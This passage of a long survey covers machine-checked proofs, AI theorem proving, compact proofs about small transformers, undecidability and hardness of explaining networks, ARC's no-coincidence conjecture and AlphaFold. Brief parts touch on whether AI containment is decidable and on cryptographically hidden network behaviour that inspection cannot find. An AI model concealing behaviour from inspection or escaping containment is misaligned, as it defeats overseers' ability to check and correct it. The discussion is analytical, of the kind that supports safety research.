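questions. Volunteers started in September 2024 and had settled all of them by April 2025, with every answer verified in Lean.

About 37 per cent of the implications are true. Only 10,657 of these needed a direct proof, because the rest follow from symmetry or by chaining implications together. Automated provers found the direct proofs easily. Since such programs can have bugs, the volunteers converted the provers' output into Lean proofs.

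To refute an implication, someone has to find a magma that obeys the first law but not the second. Computers found most of these by trying small multiplication tables or simple formulas such as $x\circ y=ax+by$. These methods failed for about two dozen refutations, which needed their own delicate constructions. The hardest took several months, and its Lean proof is just over 4,000 lines long. The language models available at the time helped with programming but rarely with the difficult mathematics.

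The volunteers also trained a small neural network to predict the answers. It was right 99.7 per cent of the time, which means about 66,000 wrong answers across the whole set. A prover could use its predictions to decide what to try first, but they couldn't replace the proofs.

When the project considered only finite magmas, one implication (and its mirror image) remained open. Volunteers sometimes obtained false proofs of it because they had misplaced "for all" in the prover's input, so the prover proved a different statement.

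*Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026) uses the project's tools to study combinations of laws. A similar volunteer effort determined the fifth Busy Beaver number, with a final proof in Coq.

### Language models learn to prove theorems

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model that proposes Lean steps with a search that uses Lean to reject invalid ones. It solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean. A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level with proofs written in ordinary language.

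Research problems came next. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that in June 2026 the best model in a test with ten such problems got six or seven basically right. That summer, OpenAI presented results on long-standing open problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Willison (2026) notes that the company published Lean proofs and claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result, but didn't say how many attempts had failed. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model needed about 88 hours to find the proof and 17 more to formalise and verify it.

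On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, largely written by an unreleased model, on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Only about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which cites the company's repository.

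OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but worries about the majority that Lean hasn't checked.

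### When the proof and the paper differ

A Lean proof guarantees only the statement that Lean checked. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and finds that they don't match. In one lemma, for example, the paper claims a stronger estimate than the code proves. The code therefore can't guarantee that the paper's argument is right.

This probably doesn't affect the result. Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the certificate covers only the proof in Lean code, which few people can follow, and not the one people can read.

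Later announcements are at different stages of review. OpenAI has published a Lean proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain problems are, is false. The group examining the proof includes two of the computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis, but they stress that their involvement doesn't certify the result, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*.

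OpenAI also says it has proved and formalised the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. The company has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists studies it. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) objects that the announcement doesn't specify what "existence" means. Until OpenAI publishes the formal statement, outsiders can't tell what Lean has checked.

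### Does an unreadable proof explain anything?

Some of the 722 manuscripts are very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out. But the quality varies, and even an awkward machine proof can contain an idea that people can use.

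The Equational Theories Project has a good example. One of its laws is

$$y\circ\big((z\circ w)\circ(y\circ x)\big)=x,$$

and it implies the simpler law

$$y\circ\big(z\circ(y\circ x)\big)=x.$$

The prover's proof starts from the assumption that some elements break the second law and reaches a contradiction in a few lines. The proof doesn't include the reason the second law follows from the first, but a reader can find it. By the first law, every element $x$ is a product of $y$ and something else, so any single element can take the place of $z\circ w$, which gives the second law.

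No one has found a comparable reason in the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples. It shows that 7,825 is the limit, but it doesn't help a reader work out what would happen with three colours. There may be no short reason, although the no-coincidence conjecture suggests that sufficiently surprising facts of certain kinds always have one.

An unreadable proof is enough for someone who only needs to know that a statement is true. Mathematicians usually also want ideas they can apply elsewhere, and automation can make them stop looking for those ideas too early. Bolan and colleagues suspect that they missed some interesting proofs because they used automated provers early on. For one law, they developed a theory that finite counterexamples later made unnecessary. They wouldn't have found the theory if the counterexamples had come first.

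### An operating-system kernel designed for proof

Proof can also cover a whole working program. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. An operating-system kernel controls memory and decides what each program may access, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.

In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that the C code of the seL4 kernel always behaves as a formal specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took roughly 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools. Designing and writing the kernel had taken just over two person-years. The work exposed 144 defects in the C code. Much of the effort went into *invariants*, conditions that must hold whenever the kernel finishes an operation, such as that two data structures record the same owner for a piece of memory.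 These invariants explain why the code works, so the proof gives a mechanistic account of the code as well as showing that it meets its specification.

The first proof assumed that the compiler was correct. In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein removed this assumption for the code it covered. They translated the binary into logical formulas and used solvers to prove that it behaved the same as the C code. The guarantee still depended on the hand-written assembly and start-up code being right and the hardware behaving as expected. It also didn't rule out information leaks through the time operations take.

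The developers designed seL4 so that it could be proved correct. They first wrote a prototype in Haskell, which is easier to translate into logic, and avoided features of C that make proofs difficult, such as calls through function pointers. They also kept most services out of the kernel and limited when outside events could interrupt it. seL4 therefore shows that people can certify a complete program of this size if they plan for it from the start. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could do the same for a program they hadn't designed, and weaker still for a trained network, because nobody chose its internal structure.

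### Compact proofs about neural networks

Testing a small network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy without requiring an understanding of how it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether a mechanistic account could make such a proof shorter.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one attention head and 8,320 weights. On average, the networks are right on 99.92 per cent of inputs. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so for the input 12, 50, 7, 31, almost all the attention goes to 50.

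The network has $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The second proof in the table uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers each, it must also be right on mixtures of them. The third proof also uses the finding that small numbers get little attention. It treats all sufficiently small numbers as a group and assumes the worst case in that group.

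| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped together | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and still gives a useful guarantee. The third is even shorter but guarantees much less. The networks' true accuracy is the same, but a proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. At a fixed length, the guarantee was usually better for networks that matched the simplified account of attention more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity.

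In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to small networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Their new explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. Earlier explanations of such networks gave no useful guarantee, which is strong evidence that they left out something important.

These are still tiny networks, and small errors make it hard to extend the method to larger ones. Gross and colleagues could closely approximate the combined effect of several weight matrices. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. A language model has many more layers through which such errors could grow. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case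 proofs with arguments about what typically happens, but these would not guarantee the result.

### Most behaviour has no formal specification

Even a method that worked on large networks would need an exact definition of the behaviour to be proved. "Output the largest of four numbers" has one, but "answer honestly" would require a definition of what counts as an honest answer to every possible question, and no one has written one. Most of the behaviour people want from a language model also lacks an exact definition. It is easy to specify the wrong thing even in mathematics, as the volunteers who misplaced "for all" did.

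One reply is to prove narrower properties. For example, a proof about an operating-system kernel can establish that a program has no access to certain files, whatever the program does, even if it runs a neural network that nobody understands. This restriction limits the damage the network can do directly, but the proof doesn't show whether the network's answers are true.

David Dalrymple and colleagues made a more ambitious proposal in 2024. They want to define acceptable outcomes within a formal model of the world, then prove that an AI system's actions lead to those outcomes. This would allow much broader specifications, but the guarantee would hold in reality only as far as the world model was accurate.

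Another approach is to use the network itself as the specification. Researchers would extract a readable program and prove that it computes the same outputs as the network, much as DeCompCert proves that decompiled code is equivalent to a binary. Nobody would have to define honesty in advance, because people could read the program and judge its behaviour. This is the most promising reply for anyone who wants an explanation, but it requires a program that people can read, and researchers have extracted such programs only from small networks that perform simple tasks.

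## What computability and complexity theory rule out

Better methods might extract readable programs from large networks too, unless there is a mathematical reason they can't. Computability theory studies which questions an algorithm can answer, however long it runs, and complexity theory studies how much computation the answers require. The best-known argument against automated explanation starts from a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953.

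### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns the function a program computes, meaning the output it gives for each input. The function has no value for inputs on which the program runs forever. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, state the theorem for Turing machines, a simple model of a computer with unlimited memory. A property of these machines is extensional if it depends only on the function computed. If some machines have such a property and others don't, the property is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can determine for every machine whether it has the property.

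A property of programs is *extensional* if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. Returning true for 2000 is an extensional property, but containing the number 25 is not, because a program that uses 100 and 400 instead can compute the same function. A property is *nontrivial* if some programs have it and others don't, and *undecidable* if no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has the property.

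The proof uses the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Suppose that an algorithm D could tell, for every program, whether it returns true for 2000. To find out whether some program Q halts on an input x, we could write:

```
def test(year):
    run Q on x
    return is_leap(year)
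```

1. If Q halts on x, `test` reaches its last line and computes the same function as `is_leap`, so it returns true for 2000.
2. If Q never halts on x, `test` never returns anything.
3. D's answer about `test` would therefore tell us whether Q halts on x. No algorithm can do that for every Q and x, so D can't exist.

The proof works for any other nontrivial extensional property. If a program that never returns anything lacks the property, we replace `is_leap` with a program that has it. If the program that never returns has the property, we replace `is_leap` with one that lacks it.

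None of this prevents us from understanding the leap-year program itself. Fox (2024) stresses in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem rules out a single algorithm that is right about every program, but does not rule out a correct answer about a particular one.

### From the theorem to explanation

The argument that automated explanation is impossible needs four premises:

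1. Anyone who has completely explained a network can answer every question about its behaviour.
2. An automated method must succeed on every network, without ever being wrong or giving up.
3. Networks can compute anything that a program can.
4. No algorithm can answer such questions for all programs (Rice's theorem).

Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, turned this into a proof by defining "explain" exactly. They study systems of connected nodes, each of which stores a value and repeatedly updates it from its neighbours' values. Under their definition, an algorithm has reverse engineered such a system only if it can find the smallest set of changes that would produce a desired behaviour, where one change alters what one node computes at one moment.

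Suppose an algorithm could find the changes that would make any given system behave in a certain way. It would return "no changes" exactly when the system already behaves that way, so it would decide an extensional property of the system. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can do this for a nontrivial property.

Some systems can meet their definition. In one of their examples, a message travels along the diagonal of a grid, and a very short program can work out which nodes to change to send it elsewhere. The impossibility proof assumes that a node can store any of infinitely many values, such as any fraction. Gurushankar and Grover prove that with finitely many values, the system is equivalent to a finite state machine, like those that control the steps of a chip.

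Dantsin and Wolpert make a similar assumption in their version of the theorem for recurrent networks. Their networks store exact fractions of any length in an unlimited number of registers, and may run forever. For such networks, no algorithm can decide in every case whether small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. Dantsin and Wolpert add that algorithms may still be able to test restricted classes of networks, just as people verify software despite similar results about programs.

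### Which premises fail for a real network

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a trained network with a fixed size, finite precision and bounded input, because such a network can't compute every computable function. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, a language model accepts only a limited amount of text at a time, and a transformer does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input and then stops. In principle, an algorithm could try every input, record the outputs in a table and use the table to check any property of the function.

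A language model can run longer by reading its own output, but it still has finitely many possible states. If it makes no random choices, it must eventually stop or repeat itself. External memory brings it closer to the theorem's conditions, although real disks are finite too.

The requirement that a method must never give up is also unreasonable. Decompilers can't resolve every computed jump, but people use them anyway.

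It is also debatable whether a complete explanation has to answer every question about behaviour. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list the claim that advanced AI is unexplainable as unproven, partly because the claim depends on equating an explanation with a proof. For example, we can explain exactly what both lines of the program `test` do without knowing whether it will ever return an answer.

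### Does the theorem cover how a machine works?

Fox argues, in reply to Alfonseca and colleagues, that Rice's theorem has been applied too widely. They argued in 2021 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent, or whether it is safely contained. They treated both as properties of the function the machine computes. Fox thinks both also depend on how the machine computes that function.

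A machine that took a year to answer a simple question would hardly seem intelligent, even if it gave the same answers as a fast one. Similarly, a machine that writes a secret into its memory, erases it and then gives a harmless answer isn't contained, because anyone watching the memory could read the secret. Another machine that computes the same function might be contained.

If Fox is right, Rice's theorem alone can't establish that these traits are undecidable. But he doesn't show that an algorithm can decide them, and many questions about a program's inner workings are undecidable too. For example, deciding whether `test` ever reaches its last line means deciding whether Q halts on x. Studying mechanisms instead of behaviour therefore doesn't avoid undecidability in general. The finite size of real networks is a much stronger reason the theorem doesn't apply to them.

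### Every machine with five states

No algorithm can solve the halting problem for all programs, but people have solved it for every program below a certain size. These programs are Turing machines that read and write zeros and ones on an endless tape. The table below describes one of them. `1RB` means "write 1, move one cell to the right and switch to state B".

| State | If the cell contains 0 | If the cell contains 1 |
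|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LC |
| B | 1RC | 1RB |
| C | 1RD | 0LE |
| D | 1LA | 1LD |
| E | stop | 0LA |

The fifth *Busy Beaver value*, S(5), is the largest number of steps that any five-state Turing machine takes before stopping, when started on a tape of zeros. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. An algorithm that computed S(n) for every n would solve the halting problem for these machines, since an n-state machine that is still running after S(n) steps will never stop. No such algorithm exists, but people can still find individual values.

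Proving that S(5) is 47,176,870 required showing that every other five-state machine either stops within that many steps or never stops. In 1990, the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever do this. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online group completed the proof. Most of the group's contributors had no academic position.

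Each of the ten entries in the table has 21 options, so there are

$$21^{10}\approx 1.67\times10^{13}$$

machines, or nearly 17 trillion. The group's program starts with an empty table and fills in an entry only when the machine reaches it. If the first entry is `0RA`, for example, the machine moves right forever and never uses the other nine, so one decision settles $21^9$ machines. The program also skips machines that differ only in the names of their states. This leaves 181,385,789.

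A computer can easily handle a machine that stops by running it to the end. For the others, the group wrote *deciders*, algorithms that each recognise some kinds of machine that never stop. Most deciders look for a set of situations that includes the starting one, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never stops. For the machine that moves right forever, "in state A with only zeros on the tape" is such a set. These sets play the same role as the invariants in the seL4 proof.

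The deciders failed on 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them enters its repeating pattern only after more than $5.41\times10^{51}$ steps, so simulation alone would never have revealed the pattern. The formal proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

The whole argument runs inside the proof assistant Coq, which enumerates the machines and applies deciders it has already verified. This takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq has to check only a 121-line file containing the definitions and the claim.

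This precedent is encouraging for neural networks in one respect, because nobody designed these machines to be easy to prove things about. But their tables have only ten entries, and the proof settles only one question about each machine. For instance, Blanchard and colleagues still don't have a full description of which five-state machines work as counters.

### Why six states are harder

With six states, the same kind of enumeration produces about 33 billion machines. One of them, called Antihydra, is equivalent to a simple number game. Start with 8. If the number is even, multiply it by 3 and halve it. If it is odd, multiply it by 3, subtract 1 and halve the result. The sequence begins

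$$8,\ 12,\ 18,\ 27,\ 40,\ 60,\ 90,\ 135,\ 202,\dots$$

Antihydra stops only if the sequence at some point has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. This will never happen if odd and even numbers keep appearing about equally often. Blanchard and colleagues estimate the probability that the machine ever stops at about $10^{-224{,}394{,}395}$. But nobody has proved that it never stops, and the question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously difficult problem about a similar sequence.

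The Turing machine Antihydra has only 12 entries in its transition table, and researchers know what arithmetic it performs. They have a complete mechanistic account of it but still can't prove whether it halts.

Blanchard and colleagues counted about 1,214 unsettled six-state machines and predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). A later list on the bbchallenge wiki has 608, counting equivalent machines once. People have started to use AI systems on the related class of machines with two states and five symbols. According to the wiki, people working with GPT-6 and a system called Aristotle settled 22 of these, with proofs confirmed in Rocq (formerly Coq), which left 37 unsettled.

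Larger machines can encode famous problems directly. A 25-state machine stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026), a 372-state machine never stops, but this cannot be proved from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

### Finite but too large to check

Trying every input always works in principle for a finite network, but quickly becomes impractical. It was practical for the small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The table shows what would happen if similar networks read more numbers in the same range.

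| Numbers read | Possible inputs | Time at a billion inputs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1.7\times10^7$ | 0.02 seconds |
| 10 | $1.2\times10^{18}$ | 37 years |
| 20 | $1.3\times10^{36}$ | $4\times10^{19}$ years |

A network that reads a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$, possible inputs. For such networks, the useful question is whether a more efficient method can avoid trying every input.

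### The cost of verifying and explaining

Finding the best short formula for a set of data is *NP-hard*, which means a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Several problems about neural networks are also NP-hard.

One is verification, for example proving that no input can produce a forbidden output. This is hard because neurons can act as logic gates. If $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, a neuron that computes

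$$\max(0,\ a+b-1)$$

outputs 1 only when both are 1, so it acts as an AND gate. Other neurons can do the work of OR and NOT. Anyone can therefore build a network that outputs 1 exactly when its inputs solve a given logic puzzle. A fast way to tell whether such a network can ever output 1 would also be a fast way to tell whether any such puzzle has a solution. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verification is NP-hard for networks of such neurons.

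Explaining a single decision can be just as hard. A *sufficient reason* is a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. If the leap-year program reads its year in binary, the final 1 of 2023 is a sufficient reason for the answer "not a leap year", because a binary number ending in 1 is odd and no odd year is a leap year. Shorter reasons are usually more informative. But a network with $n$ yes-or-no inputs has $2^n$ candidate reasons for each decision, because each input can be included or left out. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) report in *Hard to Explain* that finding some kinds of minimal explanation is NP-hard for neural networks but fast for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests.

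Amir and colleagues also show that restricting an explanation to realistic inputs can make it harder to find. Suppose a decision tree distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Someone explaining its decisions might want to ignore pictures of cats, but that requires a second model to recognise which images are realistic inputs. If the second model is a neural network, finding the explanation can be NP-hard even though the decision tree is simple.

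Finding a circuit inside a network is another search through subsets. A network with 1,000 components has about $3\times10^{41}$ possible circuits of 20 components. Federico Adolfi and colleagues analysed many versions of this problem in 2024 and found that most remained hard even if an approximate answer was enough. Some less ambitious versions were easy, so the amount of computation needed depends heavily on what a researcher asks for.

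### What the worst case means for trained networks

If a problem is NP-hard, almost certainly no method is both fast and correct for every network. But the proofs rely on networks built to encode hard puzzles, and training may rarely produce such networks. Constraint solvers have the same worst-case problem, yet engineers use them to check large circuits. The 2017 paper on verification also introduced a tool that proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons.

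These successes don't show that large trained networks are easy to verify. A language model has billions of weights, and no theorem guarantees that training avoids the hard cases, so researchers have to find out by testing their methods on the networks they care about. Someone could also use cryptography to give a network behaviour that no efficient inspection can find.

### Does every surprising regularity have a short explanation?

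The hardness results concern finding an explanation, which may be difficult even if a short one exists. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, has a conjecture about whether short explanations exist. The conjecture builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. For instance, if 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

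The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes this precise for *reversible circuits*, in which each output comes from exactly one input. The circuits have $3n$ input and $3n$ output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros.

For a circuit that behaves randomly, this would be astonishing. With $n=10$, there are $2^{20}$ inputs ending in ten zeros, and each has a chance of about 1 in 1,024 of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such cases, so the probability of none is roughly

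$$e^{-1024}\approx10^{-445}.$$

Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some reason of this kind, and a fast checker could recognise it from a hint whose length grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. For 99 per cent of random circuits, the checker should reject every hint.

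The checker may accept a circuit that lacks the property, so a convincing hint is weaker than a proof. If the checker could never accept such a circuit, every circuit with the property would have a short proof of it. That would imply NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false.

The principle doesn't cover ordinary coincidences. If about 1,000 simple patterns could appear, each with a probability of 1 per cent, about ten should appear by chance. Hilton, a researcher at ARC, explains that these don't need a reason.

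Nobody has proved the conjecture, and ARC suspects that the usual axioms of mathematics aren't enough to prove it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that the conjecture, together with one further assumption, implies much stronger versions of itself. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose testing the idea on very wide networks with random weights. They prove that these networks give nearly independent outputs for different inputs if the activation function averages to zero on normally distributed inputs. A striking pattern in the outputs of such a network would therefore be surprising.

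A trained network predicts its training data far better than a random network does. ARC cares about the conjecture because this is also a surprising regularity. If such regularities always have an explanation, there should be one for everything the network does well. ARC wants to use these explanations to estimate how often a network will fail in rare cases, and to detect when it produces a normal-looking output for an unusual reason.

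In *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the explanation is meant for an algorithm to use, so it may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. It can include long lists of facts that have no shorter form. ARC might lose confidence that networks are explainable even in this sense if the conjecture turned out to be false. Finding the explanation could take far too long even if the conjecture is true.

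## Protein structure prediction and AI-run science: prediction without mechanism

Biologists already rely on AlphaFold, a neural network developed by DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, although nobody fully understands how it works. Laboratories can check its predictions by measuring those shapes, without knowing how the network produced them.

### A protein's shape and how it folds

A protein is a chain of amino acids, also called residues, that folds into a shape. This shape largely determines what the protein can do. Predicting the shape from the order of the residues is a different problem from explaining how the chain folds into it.

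Suppose each residue in a chain of 100 could take only three positions. The chain would then have

$$3^{100}\approx5\times10^{47}$$

possible shapes. Trying ten trillion of them a second would take about $10^{27}$ years, yet many proteins fold in less than a second. Cyrus Levinthal, a molecular biologist, concluded in the 1960s that the chain must follow some kind of path instead of searching at random. A mechanistic account of folding would describe this path, including which parts form first and where the process can go wrong. The coordinates of the finished protein leave all of this out.

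Simulating the forces between atoms could in principle give both a protein's folding path and its final shape. But Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that such simulations are extremely difficult even for moderately sized proteins. AlphaFold 2, the version they describe, instead learns from known structures and evolutionary data.

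### What AlphaFold 2 takes in and returns

AlphaFold 2 starts with the sequence of one protein and searches databases for related sequences from other organisms. Suppose it finds three relatives of a very short protein, where each letter stands for an amino acid:

```
target      M A K L V G S E T
relative 1  M A K I V G S E T
relative 2  M S E L V G T K T
relative 3  M A E L I G S K S
```

When the third residue changes from K to E, the eighth changes from E to K. K is positively charged and E is negatively charged, so the two residues may attract each other in the folded protein. A real alignment needs many more sequences to distinguish such a pattern from chance. If the databases contain known structures of related proteins, AlphaFold can use those too.

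The network then works as follows:

1. It builds one table from the aligned sequences and another with an entry for every pair of residues.
2. A series of 48 blocks updates both tables, passing information between them. The pair table has to describe a possible shape, so the blocks compare its entries in triangles. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 6 from C, A and C can't be more than 11 apart. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.)
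3. A second part of the network, the structure module, starts with every residue at the same point and facing the same way. It moves and turns them separately, often breaking the chain in the process.
4. The network feeds its results back into itself and repeats the work three more times.

The output is a position for every atom except hydrogen, along with a confidence score for each residue. This score, called pLDDT, estimates how well the prediction would do on a test of local distances. For each residue, the test considers the distances to its neighbours and calculates

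$$\text{lDDT}=\frac{100}{4}\,(f_{0.5}+f_1+f_2+f_4),$$

where $f_d$ is the fraction of those distances that are correct to within $d$ ångströms. If the four fractions are 0.6, 0.8, 0.95 and 1, the score is about 84.

AlphaFold has to predict this score because it doesn't have the true structure. Jumper and colleagues compared the predicted and true scores for 10,795 protein chains that were newer than the training data. A predicted score of 80 corresponded to a true score of about 79 on average, but the correlation was 0.76, so the two scores could differ considerably for an individual protein. The predicted score is a useful warning, but it isn't an independent check because it comes from the same network that predicts the structure.

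### The blind trials

CASP, a trial held every two years since 1994, independently checks protein structure predictions. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes the procedure. Teams receive the sequences of proteins whose structures other groups are still working out in the laboratory. They submit their predictions before the structures are public, and independent assessors compare them with the laboratory results.

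One common measure of error places the predicted chain over the real one and calculates

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-y_i\rVert^2},$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the predicted and measured positions of residue $i$. In the 2020 trial, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. These figures leave out the worst-fitting 5 per cent of residues, which can include real mistakes. But by another measure, a total score that *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports, AlphaFold's lead was also very large, at 244.0 to 92.1.

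The result also held outside the competition, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newer chains that had no close relative among the training structures. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Many leading entries in later CASP trials built on AlphaFold 2, and the organisers have put more emphasis on harder targets, such as RNA and complexes of several molecules.

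### How much of biology the predictions cover

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that, after decades of laboratory work, experimental structures covered only 17 per cent of the residues in human proteins. AlphaFold gave confident predictions for 58 per cent, including 36 per cent with very high confidence. The public AlphaFold database has since grown to more than 200 million predicted structures. When most of them came out in 2022, the European Bioinformatics Institute, which hosts the database, rated about 35 per cent as highly accurate and another 45 per cent as good enough for many uses.

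Coverage here means the share of residues or proteins with a confidently predicted shape. It can't reach 100 per cent, because some stretches of protein have no fixed shape. Other gaps come from the method. AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and it is much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins.

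Even a perfect structure only partly explains a protein. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, the main archive of measured structures. Describing a protein that works by switching between two shapes takes at least two structures, and a biologist still has to find out what the switching does.

### Did the models learn physics?

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can also predict how a protein holds a small molecule. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (2025) tested whether AlphaFold 3 and three similar models respond to the forces involved. One test used CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. Positively charged residues in CDK2 hold ATP by its negatively charged end. The researchers replaced the residues that touch ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of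 the attraction. The models still mostly placed ATP in its original position.

This is good evidence that the models had learned where ATP usually goes without learning enough about why it stays there. But these programs have to place every molecule somewhere, so they can indicate that a molecule doesn't bind only by giving low confidence. The altered protein's relatives also still have the original residues, and the models may rely more on those relatives than on the altered sequence. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports a similar problem with protein shapes, along with failures of the confidence scores.

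Some evidence, however, suggests that AlphaFold 2 learned some protein physics. It correctly predicted the shape of a zinc-binding site, although it doesn't model the zinc itself, and its predicted structures contain hydrogen bonds even though it has no explicit rule for them. In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found that it could assess the quality of candidate structures without any related sequences. They argued that it had learned to approximate the energy that determines a protein's shape.

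The predictions can also be useful for finding drugs. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that searches for new binding molecules did about as well with AlphaFold 2's structures as with measured ones. This is weaker evidence that AlphaFold 2 learned physics, because separate software with its own physical rules scored the binding.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

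Nobody has a complete theory of protein folding to compare with AlphaFold's computation. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore studied planetary orbits, which follow a known law, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer received only the planets' positions, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values, and had to predict the next positions.

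The predictions were excellent. At 100 steps ahead, the average squared error was about a thousand times smaller than if the planets had simply stayed where they were. But Kepler could also predict orbits, using ellipses and no forces. To find out whether the network had got as far as Newton, the researchers trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, which is

$$F=G\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

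where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance and $G$ is a constant. A network that already used Newton's law should need few examples to learn this.

They trained it on about 9,000 systems, plus two force values from each of 1,000 test systems, and had it predict other forces in the test systems. They then used PySR to search for a formula linking its predictions to the masses and distances. Five random samples of the predictions gave five different formulas:

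| Sample | Recovered formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

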